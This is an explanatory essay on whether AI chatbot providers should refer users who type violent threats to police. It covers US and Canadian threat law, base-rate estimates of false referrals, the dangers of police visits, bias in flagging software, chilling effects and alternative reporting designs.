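Canada's constitution similarly protects against unreasonable searches. The Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists this among the rights the bill may affect, and says that a law authorising a search must not intrude on privacy more than is reasonably necessary. C-34 partly avoids this problem because it doesn't require companies to search for harmful content. But a chatbot can't interrupt a user who states a violent intention unless software recognises the statement, so every conversation would still need some automated checking.

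### Is a message to a chatbot a criminal threat?

The First Amendment doesn't protect true threats, which are serious expressions of an intent to commit violence. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court decided what prosecutors must prove about the speaker's state of mind. Billy Counterman had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, opening new accounts when she blocked him. A jury convicted him of stalking without having to decide whether he knew how the messages might seem to her.

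The Supreme Court set aside that decision by seven votes to two. Prosecutors must show that the defendant was at least reckless, meaning that he knew others might take his words as a threat of violence and sent them anyway. They don't have to prove that he wanted to frighten anyone or planned to carry out the threat.

That test is awkward to apply to a chatbot. Someone who believes that only a machine will read his words may not realise that they could frighten anybody. If he knows that the company's staff read flagged chats, prosecutors have a better argument that he took that risk. When providers explain human review clearly, including in their models' replies, it is harder for a user to claim that he didn't know about it.

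Florida's law on written threats is unusually broad. Section 836.10 of the state's statutes makes it a felony to send, post or transmit a threat to kill or injure someone, or to carry out a mass shooting or an act of terrorism, in any way that lets another person view it. Prosecutors in the Lee County case can argue that Anthropic's reviewers could and did view the woman's messages. Her lawyer can answer that she was writing something like a diary, and that Counterman requires proof that she was aware her messages could be taken as threats. Neither argument is clearly right, and no appeals court appears to have decided a case like hers.

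Other laws would be harder to use. California's criminal threats law applies only if the speaker intends his words as a threat and they put the threatened person in sustained and reasonable fear. The judge in the custody case can't fear a message she never hears about. If the police tell her, prosecutors would still have to show that the user meant his words as a threat when he typed them to ChatGPT.

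Federal law makes it a crime to send a threat across state lines, but *United States v. Alkhabaz* (1997) suggests that a private exchange of violent fantasies may not count as one. A student had exchanged emails with another man about abducting and hurting young women. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the charges because the emails weren't meant to achieve anything through intimidation. Under that test, much of what people write to chatbots wouldn't count as a threat, including some messages from people who are dangerous.

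In the United States, a provider doesn't have to settle any of this before making a referral, because the emergency exception depends on danger, whether or not there is a crime. If the man in the custody case has broken no law, the police can still warn the judge, though they may have no grounds to arrest him.

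## What does flagging cost people who are not dangerous?

The law already lets providers report far more users than they do, but a lower threshold would also send police to more people who would never have hurt anyone.

### How many referrals would be right

Suppose a provider has 900 million weekly users, about as many as OpenAI has reported for ChatGPT, and 900 of them, or one in a million, are preparing to attack someone. The provider's software flags 99% of these 900 and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. Staff review the flags, then refer 90% of the flagged users who are dangerous and 1% of those who are harmless. All these figures except the number of users are invented, and the error rates are probably optimistic.

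The software would flag 891 dangerous users and about 900,000 harmless ones. After review, the provider would refer about 802 dangerous users and 9,000 harmless ones to the police. Only about 8% of the users it referred would be dangerous.

A therapist who wrongly suspected one patient in 1,000 might make that mistake once or twice in a career. Lior's VOX-Pol article *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?* points out that a therapist sees dozens of patients, while AI platforms have hundreds of millions of users. At that scale, the same error rate produces 900,000 mistakes.

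| What changes | Dangerous users referred | Harmless users referred | Share of referrals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 802 | 9,000 | 8% |
| The software catches every dangerous user | 810 | 9,000 | 8% |
| The software catches only half of them | 401–405 | 9,000 | 4% |
| The software wrongly flags 0.01% of harmless users | 802 | 900 | 47% |
| Reviewers refer 0.1% of the harmless users they see | 802 | 900 | 47% |
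| One user in 100,000 is dangerous | 8,019 | 9,000 | 47% |
| One user in 10 million is dangerous | 80 | 9,000 | Under 1% |

The assumptions that matter most are how rare dangerous users are, how often the software flags harmless people, and how often reviewers refer those people. Let *b* be the share of users who are dangerous. The software flags a share *c* of dangerous users and *f* of harmless ones, and reviewers refer a share *t* of the dangerous users they see and *w* of the harmless ones. The ratio of right referrals to wrong ones is then roughly *b* × (*c*/*f*) × (*t*/*w*), so making any of the three assumptions ten times more favourable raises it about tenfold. With the original figures, the ratio is 0.089, or 89 right referrals for every 1,000 wrong ones. A provider that already catches 99% of dangerous users can improve this ratio a great deal by making fewer mistakes about harmless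 people, but hardly at all by catching more dangerous ones.

The assumption about reviewers may be the weakest, because reviewers read the same words that misled the software and are likely to make some of the same mistakes. The Star reports that Tim Marple, who used to work on OpenAI's investigations team, told the New York Times that false positives include fiction, fantasy and researchers testing chatbots with credible-sounding threats. If reviewers referred 10% of the harmless users they saw, the provider would report 90,000 harmless people, and fewer than 1% of its referrals would be right.

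OpenAI made just over 200 referrals in a quarter, far fewer than the 9,800 in this example. If ChatGPT had 900 dangerous users, OpenAI would not have referred about 700 of them, even if every referral was right. Either such users are much rarer than one in a million, or OpenAI does not refer most of them.

Police would reasonably want to know about someone with a one-in-12 chance of being about to attack, even though an 8% success rate sounds poor. If police stopped a tenth of the attacks, the 802 correct referrals would prevent about 80 attacks, and police would make 112 unnecessary visits for each attack prevented. If only one user in 10 million were dangerous, they would make about 1,100 unnecessary visits for each. Whether either number is acceptable depends on how those visits affect people.

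### What is known about real errors

No provider appears to have published error rates for its violence flags. OpenAI's April 2026 account of its process includes none. The company has promised to share "meaningful findings" in its safety reports, but Rijo notes that this lets the company decide what counts as meaningful.

The closest figures on flag accuracy are for images of child sexual abuse. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* (November 2026) announced a detection tool. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that reviewers at one company that tested the tool confirmed 72% of its high-confidence flags, and that one in four flagged cases at another company led to a ban. Threats are harder to classify than images, so violence flags are likely to be wrong more often.

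OpenAI estimated that the image tool would flag 48% fewer images than the older tool while finding roughly as many abusive ones. This suggests that a provider can sometimes avoid flagging harmless users without missing more dangerous ones.

Violent text has produced worse results in at least one small study, Moore and colleagues' analysis of chat logs. The researchers rejected 38% of the labels a model had applied to messages as violent thoughts. The model only had to identify whether a message expressed such a thought, which is much easier than predicting whether the writer would act on it.

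Under Britain's Prevent programme, teachers, doctors and others report someone they know if they fear that person may be drawn into terrorism. In the year to March 2024, the Home Office recorded 6,922 referrals, and expert panels took on 512 of them, or 7%. The panels may have been wrong about some of the rest. The teenager who murdered three girls in Southport in July 2024 had been referred three times, and officials had closed the case each time.

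### When police arrive

Most people whom a provider wrongly refers to the police would probably face nothing worse than an unpleasant conversation with an officer. In the US Bureau of Justice Statistics' 2018 survey, about 2% of people who had contact with police said officers threatened or used force. At that rate, 9,000 unnecessary visits would lead to about 180 such incidents. The true number could be higher, because many contacts in the survey were traffic stops, and officers visiting a suspected gunman may be quicker to draw a weapon.

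A police visit is riskier for someone in a mental health crisis. About one in five of the people whom American police shot dead from 2015 to 2024 had a known mental illness, according to the Washington Post's database. The broadcaster CBC found that about 70% of the people who died in encounters with Canadian police from 2000 to 2017 had mental health or substance abuse problems. These figures don't show how risky a single visit is, because neither organisation counted the visits that ended safely.

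Many chatbot users may be in a mental health crisis. The White Hatter, a Canadian online safety blog, repeats OpenAI's estimate that about 560,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If one user in a million were dangerous, that would be 800 people, or one for every 700 users with these signs. If 1% of the users with these signs wrote something violent, that would be 5,600 people, seven times the number of dangerous users.

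Even a police visit meant to help can be fatal. In June 2020, a worried former boyfriend asked police in Edmundston, New Brunswick, to check on Chantel Moore, a 26-year-old Indigenous woman. An officer shot her dead and later said she had come towards him with a knife. An officer responding to an AI provider's referral would arrive having heard a more alarming account of the person.

Police records can also cause harm long after a visit. In 2014, Ontario's privacy commissioner, Ann Cavoukian, investigated how Canadian police shared records of suicide attempts through a national database. US border officers could see the records and had turned some travellers away. A provider can delete a mistaken flag from its own system, but it cannot remove a referral from police records.

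### When somebody else typed the threat

A hoax can send armed police to a person who has written nothing. In December 2017, a man in Los Angeles called police in Wichita, Kansas, and claimed he had shot his father and was holding his family hostage. He gave an address he had got during a quarrel over an online game. Andrew Finch, who lived there, had no part in the quarrel. An officer shot him dead when he came to the door.

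A false threat typed into someone's chatbot account could convince police more than an anonymous call would, because it would come from a company with a transcript and the account holder's name. The person most able to do this may be a violent partner who knows the victim's password or can unlock her phone. Posing as her, he could type that she plans to kill their children, then use the police visit against her in a custody case.

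Reviewers can check whether a threat came from an unfamiliar device or place, or whether the writing style suddenly changed. These checks would help detect a stranger who had stolen a password, but would help much less with someone who lives with the account holder and uses her phone. Providers should therefore tell police which account sent the message and that they may not know who typed it.

### Groups that bear more of the errors

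Software may flag harmless people in some groups more often than in others. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Maarten Sap and colleagues trained models on widely used collections of posts that people had labelled. The models were up to twice as likely to label a post as offensive if the writer was African American. In a separate experiment, people were less likely to call a post offensive when they were told it was in African American English.

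Offensive language is not the same as a threat, so the size of the gap may differ for violence flags. But suppose 50 million users write in a dialect that doubles the rate of false flags from 0.1% to 0.2%. The software would flag 100,000 of them by mistake instead of 50,000. With the same reviewers as before, the provider would refer 1,000 harmless people from this group instead of 500. According to the Washington Post's database, police shoot and kill Black Americans at more than twice the rate of white Americans, so the group with more false referrals could also face more danger from each one.

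A person's risk of being wrongly flagged can also depend on the language they use. The consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (2022) reviewed how Meta moderated posts during the May 2021 violence in Israel and Gaza. It found that Meta had removed too many Arabic posts and too few Hebrew ones, relative to its own rules. One reason was that Meta had software to detect hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew at the time.

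Missed cases leave some victims with less protection. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) examined OpenAI's published results for its image tool in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*. The tool caught about 61% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for other racial groups. Similarly, threat-detection software that understood English much better than Tagalog might flag an English-speaking novelist but miss a Tagalog speaker's threat to kill his wife.

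### Would people stop talking?

Critics of reporting predict that users will keep their worst thoughts to themselves. In *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, Diab expects conversations to change or stop if people think anything they write could lead to a police report. Hannaford (2026), writing for the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian legal advocacy group, makes a similar prediction about users who know companies scan their chats. Neither offers data, but research on surveillance and health care partly supports their predictions.

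*Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) examined traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects. Monthly views fell by roughly a quarter within two months of the June 2013 revelations about mass surveillance by the US government. Reading these articles was legal, and almost none of the readers can have been planning an attack. The study doesn't show whether anyone who was planning one also stayed away.

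Carol Ford and colleagues (1997) tested promises of confidentiality more directly by having 562 teenage students listen to a recording of a doctor's visit and imagine that they were the patient. When the doctor promised confidentiality, 46.5% were willing to discuss sensitive subjects, compared with 39% when the doctor didn't mention it. After an unconditional promise, 72% were willing to return, but only 62% were willing if the doctor explained that there were exceptions.

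Fear of the consequences seems to matter more to people who are already hiding something. Matt Blanchard and Barry Farber (2020) questioned 66 patients who had concealed suicidal thoughts from their therapists. Seventy percent gave fear of practical consequences, such as being sent to hospital, as a reason. A new mother with intrusive thoughts about her baby might be just as afraid of what a chatbot company would do.

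Many people may still keep talking to chatbots. In a Leger poll reported by Osman (2026) in *The push to regulate chatbots after Tumbler Ridge is raising privacy fears*, 83% of Canadians were worried about AI and their privacy, yet chatbots remain very popular. OpenAI has said publicly since August 2025 that it may report users to police, and people have still typed threats. The Tumbler Ridge attacker kept using ChatGPT after losing an account. Taylor Owen, an adviser to the Canadian government, told Osman that companies already monitor conversations, so a new law would not introduce monitoring. The extra chilling effect of a legal duty may therefore be smaller than the critics suggest, at least among people who know about the monitoring.

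It is plausible that dangerous users who plan carefully will move to models on their own computers, but nobody appears to have measured this. If half of the 900 dangerous users in the earlier example left and the harmless ones stayed, the provider would refer about 401 dangerous people and the same 9,000 harmless ones, so only 4% of its referrals would be right. A reporting policy can therefore become less accurate because people know about it, even if the software and reviewers are as good as before.

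### Geist's case for transparency, and the replies

Geist, who opposes mandatory reporting, would start by requiring companies to publish the standards they use to escalate a case and an annual count of their disclosures to police. If those standards were too strict, the government could then develop uniform ones. He accepts that, in hindsight, reporting the Tumbler Ridge account would have been better, but thinks people should judge OpenAI by its process and whether the company followed it.

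Geist's main worry is that a reporting duty for chatbots could spread to emails, texts and stored files, because technology companies handle nearly everything people write. In *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI*, he compares a chat to a private message, since nobody else normally sees it. He recalls that a 2021 Canadian proposal for monitoring and rapid police reports drew heavy criticism for encouraging companies to report too much. The government's next bill exempted private messages and, with a narrow exception, did not require companies to search for harmful content. In *Everything All At Once*, Geist welcomes Bill C-34 for requiring companies to disclose their reporting practices rather than to make reports.

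British Columbia's government has asked for a legal duty to report. In a statement from the Government of British Columbia (2026), Attorney General Niki Sharma said that "we can no longer rely on companies to police themselves", and her colleague Rick Glumac called for clear national reporting thresholds. Premier David Eby argued that a legal threshold would protect the public and shield companies from privacy complaints, according to paNOW, a Saskatchewan news site. Sharma welcomed Bill C-34 when it appeared but said that it lacked the duty to report, according to the Winnipeg Free Press article *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026).

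The victims' families have argued, mainly through lawsuits that the province supports, that OpenAI knew enough to warn someone and chose not to. An annual report would have been little use to them, since it would have counted the company's decisions only after it was too late to change them.

If OpenAI's managers honestly believed that the teenager fell below their threshold for contacting the police, a law with the same threshold would not have changed their decision. Parliament would have had to set a lower one, and companies would then have reported more harmless people too. But if the managers were protecting the company, as plaintiffs allege, a duty backed by fines could have changed their decision without a lower threshold. Geist's proposal would do less in that case, because a company can publish a good standard and still ignore it.

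CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic, argues that AI companies should not set their own threshold for reporting users, since banks and health professionals have legal duties to report. Diab replies that banks and health professionals have more evidence. A bank sees the transaction it reports, and a doctor who suspects abuse can examine the child, whereas an AI company has to predict behaviour from fragments of conversation.

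Banks also show how many reports a reporting duty can produce. American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. In a 2018 study by the Bank Policy Institute, a group that represents large banks, police followed up a median of about 4% of such reports. The banks have an interest in showing that reporting is wasteful, and an unused report may still help a later investigation. But a bank report usually goes into a database, while police may feel they have to visit someone who has threatened a school. Michael German, the former FBI agent, told the New York Times that police can do little with reports that are not "timely, relevant and actionable".

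In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, Owen and Hayes support binding rules for AI companies but caution against starting with police reports. They would rather require companies to assess risks and design safer products. A model that refuses to help plan an attack protects the target without sending anyone to a harmless user's home, but refusal can't protect the target from someone who already has everything they need.

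### Designs that might reduce the harm

A provider could raise its threshold and review the remaining cases faster. Suppose stricter reviewers referred only 0.1% of the harmless users they saw, but only 60% of the dangerous ones. The provider would refer 900 harmless people instead of 9,000, and about 535 dangerous people instead of 802. It would spare about 30 harmless people for each additional dangerous person it failed to refer. Many people would accept that tradeoff if the visits often did lasting harm, but not if they usually ended in a short conversation.

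Faster review requires fewer flags or more staff. At ten minutes each, 900,000 flags would take 150,000 hours to review. Cutting false flags to 90,000 would reduce that to about 15,000 hours, so an urgent case would wait less time for review. Better software can therefore help targets even if it finds no additional dangerous users.

Since 2020, Denver has sent a mental health clinician and a paramedic to some emergency calls instead of police. Thomas Dee and Jaymes Pyne (2022) found that reports of minor crimes fell by 34% in the areas covered, without a detectable rise in violent crime. None of the team's first 748 calls led to an arrest. But the programme was for calls about people in distress, not armed people who had threatened to kill someone. A clinician would be a good person to visit a man who has written confused messages about his neighbours, but not to go alone if he is outside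 their house with a rifle.

Specialists could also phone first, or accompany police officers. A phone call might clear up a misunderstanding in minutes, but it would warn a dangerous person that someone was watching him. Few places have enough specialists to do this at short notice. American providers would also have a legal problem, because the emergency exception covers disclosures to government bodies, which might include a county crisis team but would not include a private charity.

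Diab describes a proposal for an independent clearing house, a public body with trained threat assessors. Providers would send it worrying cases, and it would decide whether to tell the police. Canada already has such a clearing house for suspicious bank transactions. Child abuse reports work in a related way. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) reports that organisations that want OpenAI's image tool must be able to review flagged material and report it to the national centre in the United States.

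A clearing house could connect a person's accounts with different companies and, if the law allowed it, check for earlier violence or access to guns. Suppose it received the 9,800 referrals from the original example and passed on 80% of the dangerous users but only 10% of the harmless ones. Police would receive about 642 referrals of dangerous users and 900 of harmless ones, so 42% would be correct. But the clearing house would hold sensitive files on thousands of harmless people, and a second review could delay an urgent warning. Diab objects that a clearing house would still depend on companies scanning millions of private conversations. As a compromise, providers could call the police directly in an emergency and send the clearing house only cases that can wait a day.

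**Notice and appeal.** The appeals that OpenAI describes cover bans, not referrals to the police. To contest a referral, a user would have to know about it, but immediate notice could provoke an attack or give someone time to destroy evidence. American wiretap law offers a model for delayed notice. People whose calls the police intercepted must normally be told within 90 days of the order's end, unless a judge postpones the notice. A provider could tell a user about a referral after the danger had passed, and send the police a correction if he showed that it was a mistake. This would come too late to prevent a frightening police visit, but it could help him clear his record.

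Users could also get a warning before the provider considers a referral. OpenAI's new warnings about child abuse material interrupt the user, explain the consequences and offer help. The company also removes the conversation and pauses access to ChatGPT for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to a ban or a report. A similar sequence could work for a man who keeps writing revenge fantasies, since it would let him stop before anyone called the police. But it would be a poor response to a threat he might carry out that night, and it would teach a careful planner what to avoid.

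Auditors could publish estimates of how often flagging is wrong. They could take a random sample of referrals and ask police how many of the people referred seemed dangerous after an investigation. They could also write the same threats and jokes in several dialects and languages and compare how often the software flagged them in each, which would not require reading real users' chats.

Missed cases would be much harder to count. In the original example, the software misses nine dangerous users out of 900 million, so auditors would have to read the chats of about 100 million people to find one. They would do better to start with known attackers and check whether the provider had flagged them. That would reveal some failures, but only after somebody had been hurt, and auditors would learn little about users who came close to an attack and then stopped.

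Publishing the results would also carry risks for the company. Too much detail about thresholds could help people evade the software, and plaintiffs could use a poor result in court. Rodriguez and colleagues say that fear of criticism or liability is a major reason companies withhold such information. Yet their own response was more favourable than hostile when OpenAI published the racial gap in its image tool. They credited the company for disclosing the gap but insisted that it investigate the cause.
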